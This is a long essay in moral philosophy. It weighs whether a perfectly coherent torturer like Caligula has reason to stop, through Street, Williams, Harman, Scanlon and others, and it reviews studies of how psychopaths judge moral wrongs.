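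Chappell therefore proposes a third reading, on which the man's psychology is the same every day of the week and he is indifferent to pain that he thinks of as falling on a Tuesday. If he mistakes a Tuesday for a Wednesday, the pain will be as agonising as on any other day.

To distinguish this man from Indy, Chappell offers each man a choice involving an experience machine, which can produce any experience. Its operators can give him intense suffering on Tuesday, after brainwashing him into believing that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. The man who is really indifferent to Tuesdays will choose Tuesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, so he was never a case of Future Tuesday Indifference. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

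This is a good objection to Street's calm man. It also avoids the complication in her other reading, where the Tuesday self had his own standpoint and rejected the plan. The man in the machine suffers, but he wants it to stop only because he has the date wrong, and he would withdraw his complaint if someone corrected him. Street's test excludes judgements that depend on false beliefs, so by that test he has no reason to object before or during the torture. His choice still seems mad, even though he is fully coherent.

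Street can accept this man too, and say that he makes no mistake by his own standards. But she can no longer claim that he seems sane once we imagine him in detail.

Caligula is an even harder case for Street than Indy, the Tuesday man. Indy seemed reasonable because Street's description removed his suffering, but nothing we add to Caligula's psychology removes the prisoner's. If we imagine an emperor who understands exactly what the rack does to a man and prefers it to the many other amusements he could think of, we are likely to be more horrified than before.

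Hopster replies that our intuitions about what a fully coherent Caligula has most reason to do may be worthless, and that perhaps we should suspend them. Such a creature might not share our evolutionary history, social practices or knowledge, and we have no experience of judging beings like that. This is a fair warning, but if our intuitions about distant eccentrics are not evidence, Street cannot rely on the impression that a well-imagined eccentric is making no mistake either.

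### Four verdicts on Caligula

When people say that Caligula is simply wrong, they could mean several things:

- What he does is wrong.
- He is evil.
- We have reason to stop him.
- He has reason to stop.

The realist's argument uses only the claim that Caligula has reason to stop. A Humean must reject that claim but may be able to keep the others.

A constructivist can easily say that we have reason to stop Caligula. Most people care about what happens to prisoners, so their own standpoints give them reason to break down the cellar door, and perhaps to kill him if nothing else works. Only someone who shared his tastes, or didn't care about the prisoners, might lack such a reason.

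She can also call him evil, because this is a judgement about his character. His coherence makes him worse, since he cannot plead that he was confused or didn't know what he was doing.

She can say that he acts *wrongly* if the word means only that the act violates standards we want everyone to live by, but not if it also implies, as moral rationalists believe, that the agent has a reason not to do it. So she can call his acts wrong only if she accepts that a moral rule can condemn someone who has no reason to follow it. Philippa Foot pointed out in 1972 that rules of etiquette work like this. Etiquette requires a man to answer a formal invitation in the third person even if he doesn't care about etiquette and has no reason to comply. Many people will feel that the rule against torture has more authority over Caligula than etiquette has over this man.

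We could test how sure we are that Caligula has reason to stop by imagining an adviser whose job is to tell him what he has most reason to do tonight. She must set aside her own wish to save the prisoner, and she can't threaten Caligula. If the realist is right, an honest adviser will tell him to let the prisoner go, and if he ignores her, he will be mistaken about his own reasons. Some people will find this obvious, but others, having condemned Caligula and resolved to stop him, will be unsure what it adds to say that he also has a reason to stop.

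Nearly everyone is horrified by Caligula, but this doesn't favour realism, because Humeans share the horror and can explain it. The conviction that he has a reason not to torture people does favour realism over Street's view, though it is probably less common and less firm than the horror. The realist's argument should therefore impress only people who have this conviction. Street would add that natural selection may explain the conviction whether or not it is true, as in her Darwinian dilemma.

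A reformed villain's judgment of his own past might seem to be better evidence for realism than our verdict on Caligula. Hopster discusses an example that critics use against Humean constructivism, a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who now despises his old racism. The man wants to say that he had reason to give up his racism even when none of his values counted against it. Hopster thinks the man's old values probably did give him a reason, which he failed to notice. If they gave him none, Hopster finds it peculiar for the man to criticise his former self for not coming up with one.

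The first half of this answer is plausible for most real racists, but the second half mistakes what the man regrets. He is troubled by how he treated people, and he need not think that his former self reasoned poorly. But this also helps the Humean. The man can say that he acted wrongly and was vicious at the time without saying that he overlooked a reason. If he insists that his victims' suffering was a reason for him all along, he asserts what Humeans and realists disagree about, and his change of heart doesn't show that he is right.

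### Do ordinary people think there is one right answer?

Realists often say that their view fits the way people ordinarily think about morality. Psychologists have tried to find out whether it does.

Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) showed people statements of fact, moral statements, conventions and matters of taste, and asked how far they agreed with each. They then told them that someone else disagreed, and asked whether the other person must be mistaken or whether perhaps neither of them was. People treated moral statements as much more objective than matters of taste and only slightly less objective than statements of fact, which supports the realist.

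But the answers varied widely from one moral issue to another, as they did in the later experiment by Wright and colleagues. Answers also vary with who is disagreeing. Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) described acts such as a man stabbing a passer-by to test how sharp his new knife is. Participants read that a classmate thought the act wrong and another individual thought it permissible. The second individual was also a classmate in one version, a member of an isolated Amazonian warrior tribe in another, and in a third an alien from a species whose main concern is to increase the number of pentagons in the universe.

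The participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The average was about 5.4 for the classmate, 4.4 for the tribesman and 3.2 for the alien. Since 4 is the midpoint, they tended to disagree that one side must be wrong when the alien was involved. Hopster infers that ordinary people may not think a coherent Caligula is mistaken, because he would be more like the alien than like a classmate.

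This inference is weak. Caligula's tastes are cruel, but he knows what pain is and enjoys power and fun, so people might not class him with a being who cares about pentagons. In addition, the alien in the experiment only comments on a stabbing, while Caligula tortures people himself.

The results are also ambiguous. Someone may say that neither side is mistaken because she thinks an alien means something different by "wrong", or because she thinks nobody can know the answer. A realist could believe either of these things. In *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, Lance Bush and David Moss (2020) found that many participants had not understood questions of this kind as the researchers intended.

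Thomas Pölzler and Jennifer Cole Wright (2020) designed a new survey to address such worries. In *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, they report that most participants denied that there were objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that moral truth depended on their own beliefs and those of their culture. If larger and more varied samples confirm this result, realists will have to stop claiming that common sense supports their view. So far this is one survey, and its results conflict with the impression that Goodwin and Darley's gave.

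These experiments have a more basic limitation as evidence about Caligula. Participants say whether a judgement about *wrongness* can be mistaken, but not whether the man with the knife has a reason to put it away. A participant could think that anyone who approves of the stabbing is mistaken and still have no opinion about the stabber's own reasons. The experiments therefore provide hardly any evidence for or against the premise that the realist needs.

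Hopster reports a study by Khoo and Knobe, who found that people sometimes say two speakers really disagree about a moral question but deny that at least one of them must be saying something incorrect. If these two claims are consistent, a Humean can disagree with Caligula about torture without having to find an error in his judgement.

### What would the realist have won?

Caligula will go on torturing people even if the realist is right that he has decisive reason to stop. This generally doesn't trouble realists, because they never claimed that moral truths could motivate people. Caligula's indifference is no more evidence against a moral truth than a person's doubt that the earth is round is evidence that it is flat.

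Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) raises a different problem, which would arise even if Caligula believed the realist. Timothy Williamson argues that there are mind-independent truths about value and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane agrees, but he denies that knowing what we ought to do settles what to do.

He asks us to imagine another standard, which he calls "ought-twin", that works much like "ought" but gives different verdicts. Suppose that Caligula *ought* to free the prisoner, but *ought-twin* to carry on torturing him. Both are facts that don't depend on what Caligula thinks, and he knows both. He still has to decide which standard to follow. It won't help to tell him that he ought to follow the first, because he ought-twin to follow the second.

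A realist might say our standard is special because it matches a deeper division in nature. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund. Two communities have different words for "tasty", and one community's word happens to match the presence of a certain chemical element in its favourite foods. That word picks out a more natural property, but nobody would conclude that the community has better taste in food. And if "natural" is a term of praise, there will be a "natural-twin" as well.

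The realist could instead deny the gap by holding that knowing what one ought to do just is having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means here. If it describes a fact, that fact will have a twin too. If it expresses a commitment, then Caligula's commitment, rather than his knowledge, ends his deliberation.

He suspects that we may not even need to know what is good when we decide what to do. A passer-by who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that she can reach him, but she doesn't need to know that helping would be good. Similarly, one of Caligula's guards can decide to unlock the cellar because a man is screaming inside, without thinking about moral facts.

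But the realist can welcome the last example. She thinks the screams are the reason to unlock the door, so she wouldn't expect a decent guard to look for another. Parfit makes a related point in *On What Matters* about someone who asks why he ought to do what he knows he ought to do. Parfit sees no puzzle in this question, because the person might not know, or might have forgotten, what makes it true that he ought to do it. If Caligula asked it, the realist could point to the prisoner's agony. If he understood that this agony was a decisive reason to stop and still asked for another reason, she could fairly say that she had already answered him.

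She can treat the twin standard similarly. Asking which standard to follow is asking which one there is reason to follow, and on her account the reasons are all on the prisoner's side. The existence of a standard on which Caligula ought-twin to continue gives him no reason to do so. Clarke-Doane will say that it gives him a reason-twin, and neither of them can make further progress with this argument. Clarke-Doane has shown that an intelligent man could know all the facts about Caligula's reasons and still regard the decision as open. But he grants that there are such facts, so he has not shown that the realist is mistaken about them.

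Clarke-Doane's argument doesn't help Street, because it applies to any theory on which judgements about what we ought to do state facts, and hers is such a theory. On her view, it is a fact that Caligula has reason to spare the senator, because this follows from his other judgements. He could know this and still wonder whether to do what follows from his judgements. Clarke-Doane thinks the only views that escape the argument are those, like Gibbard's, on which deciding what one ought to do is the same as deciding what to do. But if Gibbard is right, then when Caligula settles on torture he has made a plan that the rest of us reject, and he may not have missed any fact.

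## What can be said to a wrongdoer whom nothing moves?

A guard who decides to unlock the cellar can call Caligula a monster. If the realist is right, the guard can also truthfully tell Caligula that he has a reason to stop. Bernard Williams thought this second remark would be either false or only a disguised way of saying something else.

Williams and Street both think that a person's reasons depend on what that person is like, but Williams starts from what motivates the person, and Street from what the person judges to be a reason.

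### What a person could come to see

Williams set out his theory in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979). One of its examples comes from a Henry James story about Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. He would have an internal reason to enlist if enlisting served something he cares about, but his family know that it wouldn't. If they still say he has a reason to enlist, they must mean an external reason, one he would have whatever he cared about. Williams thinks there are no external reasons.

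Williams's theory still allows people a great many reasons. A person's motivational set, in his terms, is everything that can motivate them. It includes loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things as well as desires, and it need not be selfish. On this theory, a person has only the reasons they could reach from this set by a "sound deliberative route", as Williams puts it in *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989).

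Sound deliberation corrects mistakes. In Williams's example, a man wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that the bottle in front of him contains petrol. He thinks he has a reason to mix its contents with tonic and drink them, but he doesn't. Deliberation also involves more than finding means to ends. Someone can work out how to fit two projects into one life, which of them matters more to him, or what would count as the entertaining evening he wants. He can also use his imagination, which can create desires or remove them. A man who is keen on a new airport may lose his enthusiasm once he pictures living beside it.

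A person can have a reason to do something and a stronger reason not to. Salvatore is fond of Enzo, so on Williams's theory he has a reason to spare him, even if his code gives him a stronger reason to shoot. Caligula is different, because he has already imagined his prisoners' pain in detail and liked what he imagined.

### Why a reason has to be able to explain

Williams's argument against external reasons runs roughly as follows.

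1. If something is a reason for a person to act, he could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. An external reason is supposed to exist whatever motivates him, so its existence alone cannot explain anything he does.
3. His *belief* that he has the reason could explain it. But anyone who believes this is already disposed to act accordingly, so he now has an internal reason as well.
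4. The special feature of external reasons must therefore lie in how people come to believe in them. Their defender has to say that the person would acquire the belief, and the new motivation with it, by deliberating correctly.
5. Deliberation has to start from some existing motivation. If one of his motivations would lead him to the new one, the reason was internal all along. If none would, he has nothing to deliberate from.

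Owen's family might win him over with a stirring speech about honour. He would then want to enlist, but this would not show that he had a reason to enlist before they spoke.

Finlay (2009, *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*) thinks philosophers have widely misunderstood Williams's argument. They usually take its premises to be that a reason must be able to motivate the agent under suitable conditions, and that nothing can motivate him without some help from his motivational set. It is hard to say what the suitable conditions are. If they are the agent's present state of mind, the first premise is too strong, since Williams allows for reasons that fail to move someone who hasn't used his imagination. If the condition is that the agent is rational, a Kantian can ask what being rational includes.

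Finlay suggests that, for Williams, the concept of a reason for someone to act is the concept of an explanation of why he would be moved to act if he deliberated soundly. On this reading, the prisoner's agony is not a reason for Caligula to stop, because even sound deliberation would not move him to stop, so there is nothing to explain. This makes the argument simpler, but it won't persuade a realist. When she calls the agony a reason, she means that it counts in favour of stopping, and she can deny that this is a claim about what would move anybody.

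### The husband who doesn't care

Williams's best-known example is a man who treats his wife badly. Someone tells him he has a reason to be nicer to her, because she is his wife, and he answers that he doesn't care. The speaker tries everything she can think of and finds that nothing in his motivational set would lead him to treat his wife better.

Williams accepts that we can call this man selfish, sexist and brutal, and that we can say things would be better if he changed. He asks what we would add by saying that the man also has a reason to change. In the 1979 article, Williams says that someone who insists on this seems to be accusing the agent of irrationality, and that the accusation is "bluff" if the speaker no longer claims that anything in the agent's own motivations supports it.

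The Wingraves are a further problem for believers in external reasons, most of whom would say that the husband has a reason to change but that Owen has no reason to enlist. Owen's family use the same form of words as the husband's critic, yet they almost certainly don't mean that rational deliberation would make Owen want to be a soldier. If that is what an external reason involves, believers in external reasons have to explain why the words mean something different when the family say them.

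In practice, people seldom know that they are dealing with someone like the husband. When a sick man says he doesn't care about his health, we may tell him he has a reason to take his medicine because we suspect he really wants to get well. Williams thinks many claims that sound external are optimistic internal claims of this kind. The husband's sister may be right to keep trying, in case he misses the affection he once had from his wife. But the coherent Caligula is described as having no such hidden motive, so this hope doesn't apply to him.

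Many philosophers reject Williams's theory because they are sure the husband has a reason to change. As *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* points out, this argument convinces only people who already share their intuition. The realist's argument from Caligula has the same limitation.

### Could he have a reason that he cannot see?

In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Korsgaard accepts that reasons must be able to motivate people, but only insofar as those people are rational. Rage, grief or depression can stop someone from taking the obvious means to his own ends, yet nobody concludes that he had no reason to take them. So if a moral consideration doesn't move the husband, this may only show that he is not fully rational.

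Korsgaard distinguishes *content scepticism*, which is doubt about whether reason alone requires us to do anything in particular, from *motivational scepticism*, which is doubt about whether reason alone can move us. She argues that the second depends on the first. If reason did require kindness, a rational person would be moved to be kind, and the existence of unkind people would be no objection. So we must know that reason does not require the husband to be kind before we can know that it cannot move him.

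This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the husband's indifference settles the matter, but it doesn't show that reason requires kindness. Bagley (2017), in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, notes that Williams recognised that sound deliberation might lead everyone to morality, and that he cited Korsgaard's article on this point. Markovits uses a Kantian version of internalism to argue that it does. If no argument of this kind works, Korsgaard's point doesn't answer the Caligula counterexample.

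John McDowell's reply (1995) targets the fourth step of Williams's argument. McDowell agrees that someone who comes to believe in an external reason must come to see things correctly, but asks why that person must get there by *deliberating*. People usually learn to see what matters through their upbringing, not by reasoning from the desires they were born with. Someone whose upbringing went wrong may need something like a conversion. After it, he may see that his wife's unhappiness was a reason to treat her better all along. McDowell doesn't call the unconverted man irrational, so Williams cannot accuse McDowell of bluffing about that.

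A conversion can also go the other way. A young guard who spends years in the cellar may come to love the screams and say that he now sees what he had been missing. McDowell can call Caligula's change an improvement in vision and the guard's a corruption only by relying on his view that pain is a reason against torture. He is entitled to that view, but someone who doubts it will learn nothing from the fact that Caligula could change.

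Wang Huaping (2024), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), defends external reasons by arguing that conversion is a different psychological mechanism from deliberation. After a conversion, a person's new beliefs about his reasons can move him to act by themselves, and he can recognise facts about value as reasons. But Williams already grants that someone who believes he has a reason will tend to act on it; he denies that the reason existed before the person changed. He also sees no sharp line between deliberation and conversion, so he could count some conversions as sound deliberation. He and McDowell disagree only about conversions that do not develop out of anything the person already cared about.

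Williams also replied that a person's reasons depend on his actual character, including its faults. A perfectly temperate man might safely spend the evening in a bar with friends, but an alcoholic who knows himself has a reason to stay away. Williams concluded that we can't just work out what a well-brought-up man would do and tell the husband that he has a reason to do the same. He is right about the bar, but McDowell can agree with him there. The alcoholic's weakness changes what will happen if he goes to the bar, while the husband's indifference doesn't make his wife suffer less.

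T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), starts from the criticisms that Williams lets us make, such as that the husband is inconsiderate or cruel. These criticisms attribute a defect to him, which seems to be that certain considerations fail to move him as they should. Scanlon argues that if it is a defect in the husband not to see his wife's suffering as a reason, then her suffering must be a reason for him. Like McDowell, Scanlon does not call the man irrational, since he uses that word for people who fail to follow their own judgements. The criticism can be true even if the husband will never accept it.

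This is probably the hardest reply for Williams to answer, because it uses words that he uses himself. But the step from having a defect to having a reason needs defending. A man who cannot hear music lacks something valuable, yet it doesn't follow that he has a reason to go to concerts. Scanlon can reply that deafness to music is only a misfortune, whereas we criticise people for cruelty. Williams would agree that we do, and say that we criticise the husband because *we* care about how he treats his wife. Both can therefore sincerely call the husband cruel, but they disagree about whether this implies that he has a reason to stop.

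### Judgements that do not reach him

Some philosophers agree with Williams about reasons and ask which moral judgements we can still make about people like this. In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Gilbert Harman distinguishes "inner judgements" from other moral judgements. An inner judgement, such as that someone *ought* not to have done something or that it was wrong *of him* to do it, implies that he had reasons not to do it and that the speaker endorses those reasons. Calling him evil or inhuman does not imply either.

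Harman's test cases include a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up respecting the members of his organisation and despising everyone else. He has orders to kill a bank manager and, unlike Salvatore, has no qualms about it. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to tell this man that he ought not to kill the bank manager, although we can call him a criminal and hunt him down. He thinks it is similarly odd to say that Hitler ought not to have ordered the murder of the Jews, but not at all odd to say that Hitler was evil.

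Harman analyzes a moral "ought" as a relation among an agent, a type of act, certain considerations and a set of motivating attitudes. The speaker usually leaves the attitudes unmentioned because she assumes that everyone in the conversation shares them. The killer doesn't share them, so her "ought" doesn't apply to him. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman calls the view that different agents can be subject to different ultimate moral demands "normative moral relativism".

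It sounds odd to say that Hitler ought not to have murdered millions of people, but perhaps only because the remark is too weak for the crime. Harman replies that the size of the crime cannot be the whole explanation, because the same remark sounds less odd about Stalin, who also killed enormous numbers of people but whom we can more easily imagine feeling the force of moral reasons. Not everyone will hear this difference. Even if the remark about Hitler is odd, it may still be true. A teacher who read it in a pupil's exam might ask for more detail but would hardly mark it wrong.

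In a 1972 article, Philippa Foot compares morality with etiquette. On her view, we can still say that these people ought to act differently, even if they have no reason to. She understands an irrational man as one who in some way defeats his own purposes. An immoral man need not do this, so we can call him a villain but not inconsistent.

Foot knew that this would worry people who think morality will collapse unless everyone has to obey it. She answered that people who care about justice are like volunteers in an army, who do not always desert when they realise that nobody conscripted them. This may reassure people who already care about justice, but it does not address Caligula, who never did. Foot later gave up the view. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that acting well is part of what it is for a human being to reason well about what to do.

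Manne (2011), in *Not by Reasons Alone*, defends a form of internalism and denies that practical reason is the master concept of ethics. If she is right, we lose less than we feared by admitting that the husband has no reason to change, because his wife's claims on him don't all depend on his having one. Manne has also offered a different argument for internalism, which starts from P. F. Strawson's distinction between engaging with someone as a person, by arguing with him and resenting what he does, and treating him as a problem to manage. Offering him reasons is part of engaging with him as a person. Once nothing we say could reach him even under good conditions, we are no longer reasoning with him, and there is no point in telling him what reasons he has.

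This describes well how a conversation with the husband might end, but a person can have a reason that nobody could offer him. In an example of Mark Schroeder's, Nate loves successful surprise parties, and his friends are waiting for him in the next room. He has a reason to go in, but he would lose it if anyone told him what it was. A realist will say that Caligula, too, has reasons that we can't usefully offer him.

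### What is the point of blaming him?

When we blame someone, we usually imply that he had a reason to act differently. Gardner quotes Williams on the puzzle this creates, which is that we think we can blame a man for neglecting his wife even if he has no motivation to care about her. So if blame depends on reasons, it seems to depend on external ones, which don't depend on his motivations. Onora O'Neill, in *Ethics man and Kant countering counsels*, suspects that many externalists would reply that blame is a minor part of their view. On this reply, external reasons mainly guide what people do next, and grasping one may sometimes change what motivates a person.

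Williams answers that blame can help create the reason it presupposes. Most people want to be respected by people they respect. If the husband looks up to his brother, and his brother blames him, he acquires a motivation to treat his wife better. He may have had no reason to do so at the time, but he can come to have one because his brother spoke as if he already did. Williams calls this kind of blame proleptic, meaning that it treats the reason as already there. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, compares it to lending the car to a teenager who is not yet fully trustworthy, in the hope that being trusted will make him so.

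Tsai distinguishes four kinds of people we might blame, and illustrates the first three with someone who barges into a colleague's office. The first already cares about privacy but was careless, so blame reminds him of what he values. The second cares a little, and blame gets him to give privacy more weight or to see that it matters here too. The third doesn't care about privacy but wants his colleague's good opinion, so blame gets him to knock. Tsai admits that this is only second best, like a child who may at first share her toys to avoid punishment. The fourth cares neither about the moral consideration nor about what anyone thinks of him, and Tsai says that he is "beyond blame's reach".

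Caligula seems to be the fourth. He does care what his guards think, but only because they are armed, and he could satisfy them by hiding the torture. For Williams's mechanism to work, Caligula would have to respect someone who hates torture and want that person's respect in return. His old tutor might once have been such a person, but Caligula has tortured him.

Proleptic blame can also come close to coercion when it works. Suppose you want fast food, and your friend says that she will stop respecting you if you have it. Tsai thinks this would be worse than ordinary emotional blackmail, because our sense of our own worth depends partly on other people's respect. Proleptic blame relies on the same threat, though the threat is usually unspoken. The less someone shares our values, the more we have to rely on this threat to change him, and the more coercive our blame becomes. This is a reason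 to be careful about blaming the husband, but it hardly seems a reason not to blame Caligula if blame could stop the torture.

Bagley thinks Williams's account still leaves out something important about blame. His example is a scene from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox, who was unfaithful to his first wife, refuses to let his sister-in-law Helen spend a night in the house because she has had a lover. His wife Margaret seizes his hands and shouts at him to see the connection. She wants him to change his mind because he sees that he is being cruel and hypocritical, not because he wants a quiet life.

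Bagley finds this kind of anger puzzling. If sound deliberation *would* lead Henry to agree with Margaret, he has only made a mistake, and she could correct him without hostility. If it would not, there seems no point in demanding that he agree. Bagley's solution is that what Henry's values support may be indeterminate, so he could deliberate soundly and either come to share Margaret's view or keep his own. In her anger, Margaret demands that he come to share hers, and she is ready to oppose him if he doesn't. When he accuses her of blackmail, she lets go of his hands. She is no longer angry, and soon afterwards she announces that she is leaving him.

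Caligula's values are not indeterminate in this way, so on Bagley's account it is a mistake to address blame to him once we know what he is like. If we went on wanting him to understand, he would have a kind of power over us, because our peace of mind would depend on something he cannot give. Bagley recommends contempt or rejection instead. This is sensible advice for someone like Margaret, who can leave. But the prisoner can't leave, and he can hardly be sure that his torturer is a perfectly coherent villain rather than a bored young man who might still relent, so he has good reason to keep appealing to him.

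The guard can condemn Caligula without expecting him to agree, because other people are listening. Fricker (2016), in *What's the Point of Blame?*, holds that the basic purpose of blame is to bring the wrongdoer's moral understanding closer to the blamer's. Caligula's understanding won't change, but the other guards' might, and a man who has turned the rack for years under orders may stop when he hears someone call it evil. Bagley also allows that people may speak out for their own self-respect, whether or not the offender notices.

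The guard can restrain Caligula without convincing him of anything, by chaining him up or threatening him. If the guard holds a sword to Caligula's throat and tells him that he has a reason to let the prisoner go, even Williams would agree, since Caligula wants to live.

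## Can psychopaths tell moral wrongs from broken conventions?

The coherent Caligula and the husband who doesn't care about his wife are imaginary, so philosophers can give them whatever minds suit their arguments. The nearest real people are probably psychopaths, who tend to exploit others and show little remorse. They may not understand what is wrong with hurting people, or they may understand and not care. Psychologists have argued about this since 1995, when the British researcher James Blair reported that a group of psychopaths failed a test that most three-year-olds pass.

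### What Hare's checklist measures

Most studies of offenders use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed from a scale he began in the 1970s. An assessor interviews the offender, reads his criminal and medical records, and gives him 0, 1 or 2 points on each of twenty items, so totals run from 0 to 40. North American researchers usually call someone a psychopath if he scores 30 or more, while European researchers often use a lower cutoff.

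Eighteen of the items fall into four groups, or facets, and the other two concern sexual relationships.

- *Interpersonal*: superficial charm, an inflated sense of one's own importance, lying and manipulation.
- *Affective*: lack of remorse, shallow emotions, callousness and a refusal to accept responsibility.
- *Lifestyle*: a need for excitement, impulsiveness, irresponsibility, living off other people and having no realistic plans.
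- *Antisocial*: poor self-control, trouble in childhood, youth crime, breaking the terms of release and committing many kinds of crime.

The total therefore does not measure a single trait. The four affective items are worth at most 8 points, so a man who scored zero on all four could still reach 32 and count as a psychopath, even though he felt remorse and pity like anyone else. Such men are probably rare, because the items tend to go together, but two men with the same total can be very different.

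The checklist also doesn't measure evil. None of its items is about enjoying cruelty, and Caligula would score low on impulsiveness and lack of plans. High scorers have not always done the worst things. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) studied 37 offenders at a forensic psychiatric hospital in the Netherlands, using a cut-off of 26 for psychopathy. Four of the 14 psychopaths had committed murder, as had eight of the 23 other offenders.

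Many researchers give questionnaires to students or online volunteers instead of studying offenders. Participants rate how well statements about callousness or recklessness describe them. Someone with a high score in such a group may just be rather selfish, so these studies provide evidence about psychopathic traits in ordinary people and only indirectly about psychopaths.

### Hitting people and talking in class

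The test that Blair used is called the moral/conventional task, and developmental psychologists had devised it for children. A researcher describes someone breaking a rule and asks four questions:

- Was it wrong?
- How serious was it?
- Why was it wrong?
- Would it still be wrong if the teacher said it was allowed?

Levy (2013) reports in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three think talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but hitting someone or pulling their hair is not. On the usual interpretation, they treat talking in class as a breach of convention, which depends on what an authority has decided, and hitting as a moral wrong, because it hurts the victim whatever the teacher says.

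Blair predicted that psychopaths would treat moral rules as conventions and say that hitting is all right if the teacher permits it. He thought children learn that hurting people is wrong partly by being upset at their victims' distress, so a child who isn't upset has to learn "don't hit" the same way he learns "don't talk", as a rule that adults enforce.

He tested ten psychopaths and ten other men. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, his participants were psychiatric hospital patients in the legal category of "Psychopathic Disorder". The comparison group distinguished moral wrongs from broken conventions and the psychopaths did not, but their mistake was the opposite of the one he had predicted. They treated conventions as moral rules, and said that talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. As he had expected, they were less likely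 than the other men to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

Blair suggested that the psychopaths wanted to seem reformed because they were locked up and hoped for release. That may well be true, but if they were exaggerating their respect for conventions, we can't tell from their answers whether they privately saw a difference between talking and hitting. Levy mentions another interpretation, that psychopaths really regard every rule as a moral one. Only the finding about victims' welfare clearly supports Blair's theory, and that finding comes from ten men.

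Children seem to fit Blair's prediction better. *Callous-Unemotional Traits Moderate Anticipated Guilt and Wrongness Judgments to Everyday Moral Transgressions* describes earlier studies in which children who show little guilt or empathy said that, if an authority gave permission, hitting someone was as acceptable as leaving the classroom. This gives some support to Blair's explanation of the adults' answers, since schoolchildren have no release from custody to consider when they answer.

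The results for teenage offenders are mixed. Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam (2010) divided them into three groups by score on the youth version of the checklist. Under the normal rules, the groups distinguished moral from conventional wrongs equally well. When the researchers removed the rule against an act, the highest-scoring group distinguished less sharply than the middle one. The highest-scoring group also tended to see both kinds of act as more permissible than the lowest-scoring group did, whereas Blair's adults had been unusually strict.

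### When everyone knows that half the acts are moral wrongs

If Blair's psychopaths were trying to look good, researchers can correct for that with a test on which strictness doesn't help. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 offenders a list of transgressions and told them that half of the acts would be wrong even if there were no rule against them. The offenders had to decide which half, so calling every act wrong would have meant ignoring the instructions.

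In this version, an offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he performed, but his IQ and his scores on some individual facets of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

Levy thinks this shows less than it seems to. Blair had asked the men what they themselves thought, but the new study asked them what ordinary people would think. An anthropologist can accurately report which acts a tribe considers sinful without sharing its beliefs. The new study also made the task easier by telling the men how many acts belonged in each group. Levy notes that IQ explained 54 per cent of the variation in performance, as we might expect if the men were working out a pattern in how other people talk. The affective facet, which covers callousness and lack of remorse, also predicted worse performance.

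Levy is right that the study measured something different, but its results still count against the strong claim that psychopaths cannot see the distinction other people draw. It is harder to test whether they see it as other people do. A colour-blind man can learn that people call tomatoes red and grass green, and he will answer correctly until someone shows him an unfamiliar fruit. Psychologists could ask offenders about acts that nobody has taught them to classify. If psychopaths had only memorised the usual verdicts, they should do much worse on these questions.

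Levy predicts that psychopaths would say some moral rules don't bind them if they had no reason to make a good impression and researchers asked the right questions. This prediction would be worth testing.

### Is the distinction any good?

A psychopath who fails the task may not be making a mistake. The task assumes that moral wrongs are serious, that they harm someone, and that no authority can make them acceptable. Levy points out that these features often don't occur together. Pinching someone hurts him, but it is probably less serious than blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. A boxer permits his opponent to punch him, so punching him isn't wrong, even though the usual rule against punching people is a moral one.

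People with some respectable moral views would also fail the task. A believer who thinks that acts are wrong only because God forbids them would have to say that hitting is acceptable if God allows it. A schoolmaster who thinks that good order is sacred might say, like Blair's psychopaths, that talking in class is wrong even if it is permitted. We might disagree with both, but we would not conclude that they had no concept of morality. The task seems to test whether people hold one common view of what makes moral rules binding.

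### Would you push him?

Other researchers have avoided the distinction by asking about dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the man. If they refuse to push him because the thought horrifies them, psychopaths should be more willing to do it.

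Cima and her colleagues gave 21 such dilemmas to their 14 psychopaths, the 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance than with their own hands, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

Fourteen psychopaths are too few to support the first half of that conclusion. They were more permissive than both other groups on eight of the eleven dilemmas in which hurting someone up close would help other people, but individual answers varied so much that this could easily be chance. A study this small would probably miss anything but a large difference. The researchers also asked about conduct ("Would you do it?"), and someone may say he would do something he believes is wrong.

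Cima and her colleagues tried to check whether the psychopaths were lying by giving them a questionnaire about ordinary morality, which asked, for example, how important it is not to steal. The groups scored about the same. But the approved answers to such questions are even easier to guess than the approved answers to dilemmas, so a psychopath who lied about the dilemmas could have lied on the questionnaire too.

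Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2012) did find a difference among American prisoners. Psychopaths were more willing than other inmates to accept harm at a distance, and psychopaths with low anxiety were also more willing to accept direct harm. The sample was again small, with 48 men.

Being willing to push the man isn't obviously a moral defect. Utilitarians, who think we should do whatever leads to the best results overall, may say that pushing him is right. A psychopath who agrees with them may have added up the lives, or he may simply not mind pushing someone off a bridge, and we can't tell which from his answer.

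### What the studies show together

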